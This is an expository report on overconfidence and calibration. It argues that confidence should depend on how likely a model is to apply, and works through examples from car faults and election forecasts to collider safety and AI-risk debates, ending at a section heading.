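# Overconfidence and incomplete models of the world

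## Overconfidence, calibration and what makes a model incomplete

Overconfidence is holding a belief more firmly than the evidence warrants. *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) lists wars, strikes, lawsuits, failed businesses and stock-market bubbles among the things researchers have blamed on it. Its cause is disputed. One explanation is that people reason from an incomplete model of the situation, overlook what is missing, and end up as confident as if the model were complete. Testing this explanation requires a numerical measure of confidence and a way to check it against the facts.

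### Confidence and calibration

In this literature, confidence is the probability a person assigns to a statement being true. Philosophers also call it credence. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976), a review for the US Defense Department's research agency, treats it as a degree of belief, an internal state with no correct external value. Someone who says 70% and turns out to be wrong has not necessarily made a mistake, since 70% allows for being wrong three times in ten.

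A person is calibrated at 80% if 80% of the statements to which they give that probability turn out to be true. Suppose someone answers 100 quiz questions, says "80% sure" each time, and gets 65 right. They are overconfident by 15 percentage points, whereas 95 right would have made them underconfident by the same amount. Bad luck is unlikely to explain a gap that large. If each answer independently had an 80% chance of being right, the expected number right would be 80, with a standard deviation of 4, and 65 is almost four standard deviations below that.

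People's confidence varies from answer to answer, so researchers group answers into bands (60 to 69%, 70 to 79% and so on) and plot the percentage correct in each band against the average confidence. Perfect calibration gives a diagonal line, and overconfidence puts the curve below it. To get a single figure, researchers usually subtract the percentage correct from the average confidence, as *Known Unknowns* (Walters, Fernbach and colleagues, 2015) does. This figure can hide miscalibration, because overconfidence at the 90% level and underconfidence at the 60% level may cancel out.

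Good calibration is also compatible with knowing very little. Where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated and no help to anyone deciding about an umbrella, a point that the statistician Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, makes in passing. The Brier score, which comes from weather forecasting, takes both things into account. Write *r* for the stated probability, and let *c* be 1 if the statement proves true and 0 if it proves false. The score is the average of (*r* − *c*)², and lower is better. Lichtenstein and colleagues set out a way of splitting it, due to the meteorologist Allan Murphy:

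score = *C*(1 − *C*) + average of (*r* − *C*ᵣ)² − average of (*C*ᵣ − *C*)²

Here *C* is the share of all statements that proved true, and *C*ᵣ is the share among those given probability *r*. The term *C*(1 − *C*) depends only on how often the statements are true. The squared difference between *r* and *C*ᵣ measures miscalibration. The final term, which is subtracted, is called resolution and is large when a person can tell likely cases from unlikely ones.

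The forecaster who always says 30% scores 0.21, all of it from *C*(1 − *C*). A colleague who says 10% on half the days and 50% on the other half, and has both frequencies right, has a resolution of 0.04 and scores 0.21 − 0.04 = 0.17. The quiz-taker above scores 0.2275 + 0.0225 = 0.25, the same as someone who says "50%" to every question, so 15 points of overconfidence cancel the whole benefit of being right 65 times.

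One test of calibration uses questions with numerical answers, such as the length of the Nile. For each question, a person gives a low figure and a high one, chosen so that they are 90% sure the true value lies between them. Over many such questions, nine in ten of the ranges should contain the true value. If only 12 out of 20 do, the hit rate is 60% and the ranges are too narrow. Hit rates in laboratory studies usually fall well short of the stated confidence level. The test measures whether people know how much they don't know, so someone who knows little about rivers can still do well by giving wide ranges. A person with no idea how long the Nile is can say "between 500 and 20,000 kilometres" and be right.

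A calibration gap alone does not show that someone reasoned badly. The gap compares a person's confidence with how often they were right, whereas overconfidence in the strict sense depends on how sure they had reason to be. In *Being Rational and Being Wrong*, the philosopher Dorst (2023) calls people "over-calibrated" if their confidence exceeds their hit rate, and "overconfident" only if it exceeds what their evidence makes rational. One of his examples is Georgie, who gets most of her geography wrong because her teacher gave her an outdated textbook. She is misinformed, but Dorst sees no sign of irrationality in that. Her picture of the world was incomplete in a way she could not see, though one may still ask whether she should have allowed for the chance that her book was out of date.

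### Three meanings of overconfidence

"Overconfidence" covers three errors, and most researchers now use Moore and Healy's names for them. Overestimation is thinking one did better than one did, such as when a student believes he got five of ten quiz questions right but got three. Overplacement is ranking oneself too high against other people, as when a student thinks her score was the best in the class but half the others beat it. Overprecision is being too sure that one's answer is accurate.

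Overprecision, or being too certain that a belief is accurate, can occur even when people underestimate themselves. For example, a student may be 95% sure that she scored below five on a quiz when she scored seven. Overprecision can affect beliefs about a river or a foreign government as easily as beliefs about oneself.

Some common tests cannot separate overprecision from overestimation. In one such test, people say whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone, and then how sure they are of their answer. Anyone who is too sure has both overestimated their chance of being right and put too much trust in the accuracy of a belief, because the two errors are the same when there is one question with two options. Moore and Healy propose asking people about their total score on a whole quiz, which makes it possible to separate the two.

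From here on, this report focuses mainly on overprecision, because a gap in one's knowledge is a reason to be less sure of an answer but no particular reason to think better or worse of oneself.

### What a model is, and how it can be incomplete

A model is an account of the parts of a situation and how they affect one another. Some models are formal. In *Why I'm not a Bayesian* (2024), the AI researcher Richard Ngo gives the examples of a weather model, which has variables for temperature, pressure and humidity and a procedure for updating them, and a model of the Earth, which might just be a sphere. Most models are informal and hard to put into words, such as people's sense of a friend's character or of how liquids flow.

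All models leave things out, and often this does no harm. A spherical model of the Earth, for example, omits mountains. Ngo remarks that it works well for astronomy but terribly for deciding where to ski. A model is therefore complete enough for a question if it includes the facts, causes and possible explanations relevant to that question.

A driver's car will not start on a January morning. She can think of three possible causes: an empty tank, a flat battery and a broken starter motor. She filled the tank yesterday, and a garage tested the battery in October and found it sound. So she assigns a probability of 85% to the starter motor, 10% to the battery and 5% to the tank. Her model may be incomplete in any of three ways.

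She is *missing a fact* because she has not checked whether the headlamps shine at full strength. Dim lamps would point to the battery. Her model already includes the brightness of the lamps as a variable, but she doesn't know its value.

*A missing cause.* There was a hard frost overnight, and cold reduces the current a battery can deliver. The driver knows about the frost because she just scraped it off the windscreen, and she has the battery on her list. But her model doesn't link the two, so she thinks the October test rules out the battery. More facts about the weather would not help until she saw that the weather mattered.

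*A missing hypothesis or concept.* Many cars have an immobiliser, an anti-theft device that stops the engine from starting unless it detects the right chip in the key. A driver who learned about engines decades ago may never have heard of one, so when it stops her car from starting, she cannot list it as a possible cause. Her probabilities for the battery, the fuel and the starter motor still add up to 100%, so they include the share that should have gone to the immobiliser. She could have reserved some probability for the possibility that the cause is none of the three, which philosophers and statisticians call the catch-all, although it is far from obvious how much to reserve.

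Economists have a formal theory of this last problem. Schipper (2014) surveys it in *Unawareness* and distinguishes a lack of information from a lack of conception. A gambler at a roulette wheel faces risk, because she can list every outcome and assign a probability to each. Under what economists call ambiguity, people can list every relevant possibility but struggle to assign the probabilities. Under unawareness, their list is incomplete because they have not conceived of some of the possibilities.

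Nuclear engineers make a similar division because they must estimate the risk of accidents that have mostly never happened. Guidance from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) separates three kinds of uncertainty. Parameter uncertainty is about the value of a number, such as a pump's failure rate. Model uncertainty is about how to represent part of the plant, such as leakage from a pump's seals. Completeness uncertainty is about what the analysis omits. The match with the car is only rough, because choosing between two known ways to model a leak is different from overlooking the leak. But the arithmetic can go wrong in the same way. Everett and Dezfuli (2018), in *A Bayesian Solution to Incompleteness in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, point out that such calculations implicitly assume a complete model. The model includes only the known causes of accidents, which for a new system may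 be a small fraction of all causes, so the estimated risk is too low.

### Known and unknown unknowns

Whether a gap in someone's knowledge lowers their confidence depends on whether they notice it. Walters and colleagues define a known unknown as relevant evidence that people know they lack when making a judgement, and an unknown unknown as relevant evidence that they don't know they lack. They divide unknown unknowns into retrievable and unretrievable ones. Their example is the question of how likely Iraq was to have nuclear weapons, which intelligence analysts faced before the 2003 invasion. An analyst who notes that she doesn't know whether Iraq has enriched uranium has a known unknown. A colleague who knows that a bomb needs enriched uranium but doesn't think of it while making the estimate has a retrievable unknown, because a prompt would bring it to mind. A layman who never learned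 what bombs require has an unretrievable unknown, because he can't arrive at it by reflection and has to be taught.

The distinction does not line up with the three kinds of incompleteness. The driver who has not thought of the headlamps would probably do so if a friend asked her what else she could check. She could think of the frost only if she had once learned what cold does to batteries. She could not think of the immobiliser until someone mentioned it.

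People cannot identify the concepts they are missing. In Schipper's formal treatment, people never know that they are unaware of a specific event, because naming it would mean they had thought of it. They can know only that such events may exist. Schipper gives the example of the sale of a firm whose shares are worth $100. The owner knows that a lawsuit might take $20 off each share but has never imagined a certain new use for the firm's product, which would add $20. The buyer has thought of the new use but not the lawsuit. The lawsuit is therefore a known unknown to the owner and an unknown unknown to the buyer, and the reverse is true of the new use. Since people differ in what they are unaware of, someone with a different background can sometimes supply a concept that the first person lacks.

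Sometimes nobody can name the possibilities a model leaves out. In *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms* (2023), Ngo imagines someone 200 years ago who wonders whether physics will be the fastest-moving science of 2023. This person could consider every science then known, and every future one they could imagine, but would almost certainly not think of computer science. They could still reserve some probability for sciences that no one had yet conceived. But they would have to choose the amount by reasoning about their own ignorance, because they couldn't calculate it from a model that doesn't include computer science. According to the Unawareness Project, a research programme at the University of California, Davis, there are several theories of how to make decisions under known unknowns, but no tractable general theory for unknown unknowns.

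### The thesis

People are overconfident because they reason from models that leave out relevant facts, causes or hypotheses, and they set their confidence as if nothing were missing. Their confidence should instead depend on how complete the model is, and they should hold no firm opinion on a question for which their model is poor.

The descriptive half is close to a theory that Moore has since developed in *Overprecision is a property of thinking systems* (2022), which attributes excessive certainty to neglecting the ways one could be wrong, which are often too many to consider. The half about what people should do is Ngo's. He holds that nobody should be very confident about a complex domain if nobody has a sophisticated model of it, and his example is superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Someone could accept either half without the other. For example, people might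 neglect what they are missing, but this might do little harm if what they miss seldom matters.

The claim about how people should reason has to rest on argument and probability theory, but we can test the claim about how they do reason by observation. The relevant evidence includes laboratory tests of calibration, experiments in which participants see only part of the relevant information, the forecasting records of professionals, and episodes in which scientists or engineers were sure of a result and later found what they had missed. It also includes trials of prompts that ask people to think about what they lack, and studies of people who apply a favourite concept to cases it does not explain.

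A calibration gap alone is weak evidence of an incomplete model, because an older explanation also predicts one. Walters and colleagues contrast their account with this older one, in which people seek out and overweight evidence for the answer they already favour. The driver who is 85% sure that the starter motor is at fault may have overlooked the frost, or she may have considered it and dismissed it because she had already made up her mind. Her confidence would be the same in both cases, but a reminder about what cold does to batteries should lower it much more if she had overlooked the frost.

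## The argument that confidence should depend on how complete the model is

In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), the economist John Maynard Keynes distinguished a probability from the amount of evidence behind it. He illustrated the difference with two urns. One holds black and white balls in equal numbers, and the other holds them in an unknown proportion. A person drawing a ball should give white a probability of one half in both cases, yet she knows far more about the first urn. Keynes called the amount of relevant evidence behind a probability its "weight". New evidence can raise or lower a probability, but in his account it always adds weight. Later in the book he linked weight to how complete a person's information is and thought it might matter in practical decisions, though he admitted he was unsure how important the idea was.

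A low weight of evidence is not by itself a reason to lower confidence. One half is the right probability of drawing white from either urn, but only draws from the unknown urn can change it. Suppose she treats every proportion in the unknown urn as equally likely and then draws five white balls in a row, putting each one back. The probability of another white rises to 6/7, whereas for the even mixture it would stay at one half. Thin evidence justifies lower confidence only if she also counts the possibility that the model itself is wrong.

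### From a model's answer to a person's confidence

In *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2010) distinguishes the level of confidence inside an argument from the level that a person looking at it from outside should have. He imagines an election model that gives the incumbent 999,999,999 chances in a billion of winning. Political scientists sometimes write models that have nothing to do with reality, programmers leave bugs in them, and website staff can attach the percentages to the wrong candidates. Each of these errors happens more often than once in a billion, so if the incumbent loses, a faulty model is by far the most likely explanation. Someone who knows nothing else about the election should therefore be much less sure of the result than the model's figure suggests.

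*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) had already applied this reasoning to scientific reports on catastrophes. If a report puts a risk at one in a billion, they write, that is the risk assuming the report's argument is sound. The estimate cannot fully include the chance that the argument is flawed, because assessing that chance would take a higher-level argument, which could also be flawed.

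Ngo's claim about complex domains adds the last piece. Put together, the argument runs:

1. A model gives the probability of a conclusion on the assumption that the model applies to the question.
2. The model may not apply, because it omits a fact, a cause or a hypothesis that would change the answer. The more it omits of what bears on the question, the likelier this is.
3. If the model does not apply, the person has to fall back on whatever else they know, which supports some probability of its own.
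4. Confidence should be the average of the model's probability and the fallback probability, weighted by the chance that the model applies and the chance that it does not.
5. On some questions nobody has a model that is likely to apply, and what people would fall back on leaves the answer open.
6. So nobody should be very confident about the answers to those questions.

The averaging rule follows from the axioms of probability. Anyone who wants to resist the conclusion has to dispute something else, such as how likely a model with gaps is to fail, or what a person should fall back on when it does. In symbols,

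confidence = *m*·*p* + (1 − *m*)·*q*

where *m* is the chance that the model applies, *p* is the probability it gives the conclusion, and *q* is the fallback probability. Suppose a model gives a conclusion 95% and has a 60% chance of applying. With a fallback of 50%, confidence should be 0.57 + 0.20 = 0.77. With a fallback of 90%, it should be 0.57 + 0.36 = 0.93, barely below the model's own figure.

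The same formula can be written as *p* − (1 − *m*)(*p* − *q*). Doubt about the model moves confidence from the model's answer, *p*, towards the fallback, *q*, and moves it further when the two are further apart. If they are equal, the model's incompleteness doesn't change how confident a person should be. If the fallback is higher, admitting that the model is incomplete should make a person more confident.

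The case of the driver whose car will not start shows how to choose *q*, the fallback. Her model gives an 85% probability that the starter motor is to blame. Suppose she thinks the model has a 90% chance of applying. If it could fail only because the cause is missing from her list, as the immobiliser was, then the starter motor cannot be to blame when the model fails. The fallback is zero, and her confidence should be 0.9 × 0.85, or about 77%. If the model is more likely to fail because it lacks a link, such as the effect of frost on batteries, the starter motor could still be to blame. The fallback might then be 20%, which gives 79%. And if her brother has already replaced the starter motor twice in the same kind of car, she has reason to suspect the part whether or not her model applies. The fallback could then be as high as 85%, in which case her confidence would stay at 85% however much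 she doubted her grasp of engines.

People sometimes object that a flawed model is as likely to err in one direction as in the other, so the errors cancel. The bug in Alexander's example might have hidden that the incumbent's true chances of winning were 999,999,999,999 in a trillion. Alexander answers that someone who knew nothing about an election would start near 50% and would need strong information to move far from it. Any weakness in that information should move their estimate back toward 50%. If a madman reported that an angel had given the incumbent the same one-in-a-billion odds of losing, nobody would think the figure was as likely to be too high as too low.

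A lottery is different. Bob holds one of a billion tickets, and the draw may be rigged, but there is no more reason to think it is rigged for Bob than for anyone else. The model and the fallback both put his chance of winning at one in a billion, so Alexander sees no need to adjust it. Very small probabilities are therefore reasonable when the fallback is also very small.

The 2016 American presidential election illustrates the gap between inside and outside confidence. Just before the vote, the Princeton Election Consortium's *All estimates point toward HRC>50% probability. What determines the exact number?* defended a 98 to 99% chance of a Hillary Clinton victory. The post also reported that a more conservative assumption would lower the figure to about 95%, more than tripling her chance of losing, which suggests that the choice of model mattered more than the poll data. The rival forecaster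 FiveThirtyEight, it noted, was at 60 to 70%. Clinton lost. One result cannot show that a forecaster is badly calibrated, but her defeat was about 23 times as probable on a 65% forecast as on a 98.5% one.

### Very small risks

The formula changes tiny probabilities the most. Ord and colleagues take the report that puts a catastrophe at one in a billion and suppose that its argument looks very solid, with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious flaw. They also suppose that, if there is a flaw, the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand. The possibility of a flaw then contributes 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million, which makes the total probability about a thousand times the report's figure. If the catastrophe did happen, the odds would be about a thousand to one that the report had been flawed.

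An adjustment of this size barely changes a moderate probability; in Ord and colleagues' example, 10% becomes 10.001%. They add that the correction is worth making only when the stakes are very high, since an extra one-in-a-million chance of a house fire is nothing to worry about. The same doubt should also lower a probability that an argument puts extremely close to 100%.

Ord and colleagues chose the one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw for illustration, and retraction records suggest that it is rather optimistic. Journals had retracted about 6 in 100,000 papers in a large biomedical database. The researchers who counted the retractions estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so Ord and colleagues treat such rates as a minimum for serious errors, though they allow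 that physics may do better than medicine.

An argument can also fail at several levels. They split the chance that it is sound into the chance that the background theory is adequate, the chance that the model derived from the theory is adequate, and the chance that the calculations are correct:

P(sound) = P(theory) × P(model, given the theory) × P(calculations)

They apply this split to the safety case for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), a particle accelerator on Long Island. Some physicists had wondered whether its collisions could create "strange matter", which might convert the whole Earth into more of itself. The safety analysis used about thirty steps to put the risk below two in a billion per year. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of a mistake, the analysis had about a 0.3% chance of containing one. Even if the chance of disaster given a mistake were only one in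 a thousand, this would add three in a million to the risk, some 1,500 times the stated limit.

The RHIC safety argument did turn out to have a flaw. It relied partly on the fact that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Earth. After the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that nobody would be around to observe the Earth if it had been destroyed, so its survival proves less than it seems to. But when they corrected for this, their upper limit on the risk was even lower, at under one in a trillion per year. A flaw in a safety argument is a reason to use the fallback probability, which may be very small.

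Most of the disagreement about the Large Hadron Collider at CERN is about how likely a disaster would be if the safety argument were unsound. Ord and colleagues calculate that if the argument has a one in 10,000 chance of being unsound, this probability must be under 0.15% to keep expected deaths below 1,000, with 6.5 billion people at risk. They consider it too bold to assume so low a value without a separate argument. A commenter on Alexander's essay supplied one. The theories on which a collider might make microscopic black holes also imply that the holes evaporate, and if those theories are wrong, there is less reason to expect black holes at all. This is a good reply because it estimates the probability by considering what would be true if the model failed, but it does not cover an unknown theory on which black holes form and last.

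*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts that Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote a leading safety analysis of the LHC, spoke at Oxford of disaster probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. That figure may be correct if the analysis is sound. But for the overall probability of disaster to be that low, the chance that the analysis is flawed, multiplied by the probability of disaster if it is, would also have to be below 10⁻⁴⁰. Alexander's rule of thumb is that an argument that is 99% likely to be sound can lower the probability of disaster by at most a factor of a hundred, whatever number it produces.

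A second argument helps if it does not share the weaknesses of the first. In their analysis, Mangano and Steven Giddings gave no probability and relied on three arguments for safety, each of which matters only if the ones before it fail. First, several physical theories imply that small black holes decay quickly. Second, if they did not decay, they would probably keep their electric charge, so the ones made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth long ago. Third, if stable, neutral black holes were possible, they would either take longer than the planet's natural lifetime to consume it or have already destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can see.

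Ord and colleagues also apply the method to their own argument. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and that people should take reports at face value. The overall risk is then 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶, or about one in ten million, still a hundred times the report's figure. Doubts about models do lead to doubts about those doubts, and so on without end, but this regress is somewhat less worrying because each further doubt changes the estimate by less than one might fear.

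The argument does not forbid every action. Dropping a pencil might conceivably end the world, but not dropping it seems just as likely to, so the two possibilities cancel out. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) discusses a similar objection called "Pascal's mugging", which is that if tiny probabilities count, anyone can block any action by alleging a large enough disaster. It replies that this objection doesn't apply to AI, because the probabilities people put forward there are far from tiny.

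### Doubt about a model is not reassurance

Ngo's 2023 essay applies this way of thinking to AI risk. Some people report the probability their own model gives, while others first discount it for whatever the model may have missed. Ngo calls the second practice "Knightian", after the economist Frank Knight, who in 1921 distinguished measurable risk from unmeasurable uncertainty. If a speaker who doesn't apply the discount says 95%, a listener who expects it will find the number absurdly high, and the speaker may think the listener is refusing to engage.

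The commenter dxu objected that doubt about a model doesn't favor the comforting conclusion in particular, and the formula supports this. Suppose one person's model puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 95% and another's puts it at 1%, both models have a 60% chance of applying, and both people would fall back on 50%. The pessimist should come down to 77% and the optimist should go up to about 21%. If both would instead fall back on 1%, because new technologies have so far not destroyed humanity, the pessimist should drop to 57% and the optimist should stay at 1%. Whether doubt raises or lowers an estimate depends on the fallback, so anyone who cites uncertainty as grounds for calm needs to argue for a low one.

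Some people go from "nobody can predict this" to "it will be fine" without arguing for the conclusion. *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* is Alexander's reply to the economist Tyler Cowen, whom he accuses of this mistake. Cowen had written that every particular outcome of advanced AI, including catastrophe, is a distant possibility, and that society should take the plunge. Alexander put the risk at 33% and expected that in most futures Cowen would end up teasing him about it, but he said this would not make the inference valid.

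A low fallback can still be defensible. Someone might argue that predictions of doom have a poor record, or that a catastrophe requires many things to go wrong together. Someone else might answer that other species have usually fared badly when a more capable one arrived. Both are arguments about *q*, and pointing out that a model of AI is incomplete does not settle which is right.

### Putting a number on what nobody has thought of

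Ngo argues that people can estimate *m* by judging how much they are likely to be missing, even though they don't know what it is. If they knew, they could add it to the model. They can look at the track record of similar claims and at the type of evidence behind this one. A conclusion based on repeated experiments deserves more trust than one based on a chain of verbal reasoning, even when nobody can find a fault in the reasoning. The person wondering 200 years ago which science would move fastest in 2023 could have noticed that new sciences kept appearing, even without being able to name computer science.

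Ord and colleagues use the retraction rates this way. The method works best when there are many comparable cases, and people often disagree about which cases are comparable. A biomedical rate may be a poor guide to errors in particle physics, and a worse one to errors in forecasts of what societies will do. *Probing the Improbable* therefore uses records from several fields. In hospitals, for example, where staff have strong reasons to get the arithmetic right, 1 to 2% of drug administrations involve a dosing mistake. Ord and colleagues conclude that one error per thousand simple calculations is a reasonable guess for risk analysts, which is rough but better than assuming they never make mistakes.

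*Big Bang, Low Bar* defends rough figures on practical grounds. The engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* also lacked large statistical trials. When a decision is unavoidable and doing nothing is one of the options, people have to work with probabilities that are imprecise, contested and based on experts' qualitative judgements. This argument shows that someone who must act needs an estimate, but not that the estimate will be reliable.

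*q* is usually the harder quantity to estimate. Suppose a person knows only that it lies between 0 and 1. Then confidence can lie anywhere from *m*·*p* to *m*·*p* + (1 − *m*). With *p* at 95% and *m* at 60%, that is from 57% to 97%. With *m* at 99%, it is from 94% to 95%. The width of the range is 1 − *m*, so the range is narrower when the model is more likely to apply. Keynes's idea of weight is similar. A single figure such as "77%" from someone with a poor model can therefore imply more precision than the person has. Giving *m*, *p* and *q* separately would be more informative, though few people do.

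A commenter on Ngo's essay suggested a way to make such statements easier to check. Someone who is 90% confident of an outcome can list the assumptions behind the estimate (for example, that running AI systems stays cheap or that a company keeps behaving as it has) and describe what the world would look like if those assumptions failed. Someone else objected that this covers only the kinds of failure the forecaster can foresee, and that the forecast might rely on the wrong concepts. The commenter replied that events would then visibly depart from the forecast. That may be so, but the departure could become visible too late to help with the decision at hand.

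In his later essay, Ngo is less hopeful about putting numbers on this. He treats assigning probabilities to competing hypotheses as a special case, suited to situations where people have already worked out every relevant hypothesis and exactly one is true. He thinks most of science consists of constructing the hypotheses. One reader, a former experimental physicist, recognised his own habits in this. Asked to choose between two popular theories, he would give them perhaps 15% and 5% and leave 80% for something else, possibly close to one of the two. With so much probability left for unspecified theories, he had come to find it more useful to build models and look for evidence than to refine the percentages. Probability theory offers some results on how a reasoner fares when the true hypothesis is missing from the list, but no rule for how much probability to reserve for it.

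### Strong evidence and what it leaves open

In everyday life, people often become very sure of things very quickly, and with good reason. In *Strong Evidence is Common* (2021), Mark Xu gives the example of telling someone his name. Beforehand, the odds that a given stranger was called Mark Xu were at best one to a million. Afterwards, the listener would probably have bet at 20 to 1 that his driving licence said so. Hearing the name therefore shifted the odds by a factor of 20 million, or about 24 bits, where each bit doubles the odds. A Wikipedia page that names a country's capital is equally strong evidence. If evidence this strong is everywhere, a general policy of caution looks like a mistake.

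Xu is right about the size of the shift, but the listener still ends up at 20 to 1, or about 95%. The remaining 5% is mostly the chance that her model, in which people give the name on their licence, does not apply. Readers of the essay pointed out that Xu might have a middle name, or go by an English first name that appears on no document. Hearing him repeat "Mark Xu" to somebody else would barely help, because a man who goes by an informal name would say it both times. Strong evidence can easily make a very improbable claim likely, but getting from likely to nearly certain is much harder, because every way the evidence could mislead must then be improbable too.

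Xu's everyday examples also all involve a reliable source that reports the answer. He then suggests that it may be easy to find the 200-to-1 evidence that would make someone at least 50% sure of being among the top 1% of traders, but there is no such source for trading skill. A reader objected that a trader's returns in one period predict the next period's returns very poorly, so even two good years may well be luck.

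Ngo blames the slogan that strong evidence is common for some of the overconfidence about superintelligence. He remarks that if every physicist with a doctorate who was trying to unify quantum theory with gravity had contributed a single usable bit, they would have solved the problem many times over. They had plenty of data but lacked a theory for it to support. Evidence can shift the odds between two hypotheses only if they imply different observations. If both fit everything observed so far, more evidence of the same kind won't change the odds, and it cannot add a hypothesis that nobody has formulated.

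### Self-doubt in general

If everyone's models are incomplete and people tend to be overconfident, it may seem that everyone should trust themselves less. *In defence of epistemic modesty* recommends something close to this. It distinguishes a person's credence "by my lights" from their credence all things considered. Someone might put a claim at 80% on their own assessment of the evidence, but at 60% after allowing for the views of people whose judgement is as good. The essay advises reporting the 80%, because others can then combine it with their own assessments without counting anyone's opinion twice.

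In *Against Modest Epistemology* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who has also argued with Ngo about how far deep theories can support forecasts, criticized the general policy of rating your own reliability by the average of everyone who makes the same broad claim about themselves. Someone who trusts Bayes's rule and someone who trusts scripture both believe they have a good method, and under this policy neither may appeal to what sets their method apart. People who are dreaming also usually think they are awake. If a third of all the moments in which people think they are awake are dreams, the policy implies that a reader of his essay should put a probability of about 33% on being asleep. But someone who is awake has far better evidence of it than this probability suggests, even though a dreamer could claim to have the same evidence.

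The example is a reason not to set *m* by a crude average, but it isn't an objection to the formula. *m* is the chance that this model applies to this question, and a person should estimate it from everything they know about the model. Yudkowsky's advice is compatible with this. He recommends spending most of one's time on the subject itself and some on how reliable one's own and other people's thinking has proved, judging one's own brain by the same standards as any other. He describes disagreeing with a colleague, Anna Salamon, about how to teach people to ignore sunk costs. She wanted to improvise a lesson and see what happened, but he spent two months on a script, which failed. He concluded that her judgement about when to trust an argument was at least as good as his, and he became slower to disagree with her in particular.

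General statistics on overconfidence are still useful when nothing more specific is available. A person who has never checked their own 90% confidence ranges, and learns that other people's contain the true value only 60% of the time, would be unwise to assume they are an exception. Once they have a track record of their own, it should count for more. Yudkowsky says he would take modesty seriously if modest people outperformed others, and forecasting tournaments can at least test whether they do.

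### When an incomplete model is good enough

Every model leaves something out, so if any omission were enough to lower confidence, nobody could be sure of anything. Newtonian mechanics omits the curvature of space and time, and physicists regard it as strictly false. They can still use it to predict when the next solar eclipse will begin, and the omission is no reason to be less confident in that prediction. The same theory fails badly for the orbitals of electrons. Ord and colleagues therefore ask whether a theory or model is adequate instead of whether it is correct, where an adequate one predicts the features that matter with the precision the question requires. A climate model that gets only global temperatures right may be adequate for estimating global warming but useless for predicting rainfall in a particular valley.

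This also addresses a difficulty that Ngo raises about assigning probabilities to models. He holds that models are true to a degree, and that even general relativity is not fully true because it conflicts with quantum mechanics. If so, it makes little sense to ask for the probability that a model is true, and *m* would be meaningless. But the statement "this model will give the time of the eclipse to within a minute" is either true or false, and a person can be more or less sure of it. Several commenters defended the ordinary use of probability against Ngo in a similar way, by making a vague statement precise and then assigning it a probability.

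A model that is adequate under one set of conditions may not be adequate when they change. Sandberg discusses this in his blog post *Don't Worry*, which is about early assurances that a nuclear chain reaction could not run away. The evidence was solid for natural uranium but did not extend to plutonium or to uranium with a moderator, a material that slows neutrons. Sandberg concludes that evidence from known conditions supports "it cannot happen" only if nobody can change the conditions, or the result extends smoothly beyond them, or the impossibility is relevant to the danger in question. He thinks arguments that AI will stay safe because it is unreliable have the same weakness.

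People can also have a good model of something that has never happened before. In an online debate about AI risk, one participant imagined the inhabitants of a planet that no meteor had ever struck, who see a body the size of the Moon heading straight for them. Their physics is adequate, so they can be confident of the outcome. His opponent accepted the example but denied that AI resembles it, because the aliens agree on the mechanism and the people arguing about AI do not. The disagreement over Ngo's claim about superintelligence is largely about whether existing knowledge of algorithms, economics and politics is adequate for a particular question. If it is, a person may answer that question confidently, and a reader sympathetic to much of Ngo's essay doubted that it had ruled this out. Otherwise, strong confidence in either safety or catastrophe has to come from the fallback.

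More detail does not always make a model more likely to apply. The thirty steps of the RHIC analysis covered a good deal of physics, but each step could introduce an error. Adding a relevant cause fills a gap in the model, but it may do more harm than good if the modeller knows little about that cause. Completeness is useful to the extent that it makes the model adequate for the question.

The thesis therefore needs amending. A person should ask how likely their model is to be adequate for the particular question, judging by what it omits, how similar models have performed and what kind of evidence supports it. If it is likely to be adequate, they can be as confident as the model warrants, however much it leaves out. If it isn't, they should move towards what they would believe without it. This usually makes them less sure, because models tend to give more definite answers than background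 knowledge does, but it can also make them surer or lead them to take a tiny risk more seriously. Someone with a poor model can still hold a firm opinion if something outside the model supports it.

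## What probability theory says about reasoning with a missing hypothesis

Bayes' rule is the standard method for revising probabilities when new evidence comes in. It is simplest in odds form. A person starts with some odds between two hypotheses (the prior odds) and multiplies them by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if one hypothesis is true than if the other is:

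posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The rule compares the hypotheses on a person's list. A small example shows what happens when the true one is not on it.

### A fair coin and two wrong hypotheses

Ruth borrows a coin from a conjuror. She knows he owns two trick coins, one that lands heads 60% of the time and one that lands heads 40%, and she assumes he has lent her one of them. In fact he has lent her an ordinary coin. She starts with odds of 1 to 1 between the two trick coins, tosses the coin 100 times and gets 55 heads.

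A head is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 times as probable with the 60% coin as with the 40% coin, so each head multiplies her odds by 1.5 and each tail divides them by 1.5. The 45 tails cancel 45 of the 55 heads, and the remaining ten heads bring the odds to 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1. Ruth is now 98% sure she has the 60% coin. Her arithmetic is correct and her flips were not unusual, since a fair coin gives 55 or more heads about 18% of the time.

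Suppose she had also considered a fair coin and given each of the three hypotheses a prior of one third. A result of 55 heads is halfway between the average for the fair coin, 50, and the average for the 60% coin, 60, and it is almost equally probable with either. Her probabilities would be about 50% for the fair coin, 49% for the 60% coin and 1% for the 40% coin.

The odds between the two trick coins are 58 to 1 in both calculations. Ruth goes wrong when she converts those odds into a probability, because she has to assume that the probabilities of the two hypotheses add up to 100%.

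### Why more evidence makes it worse

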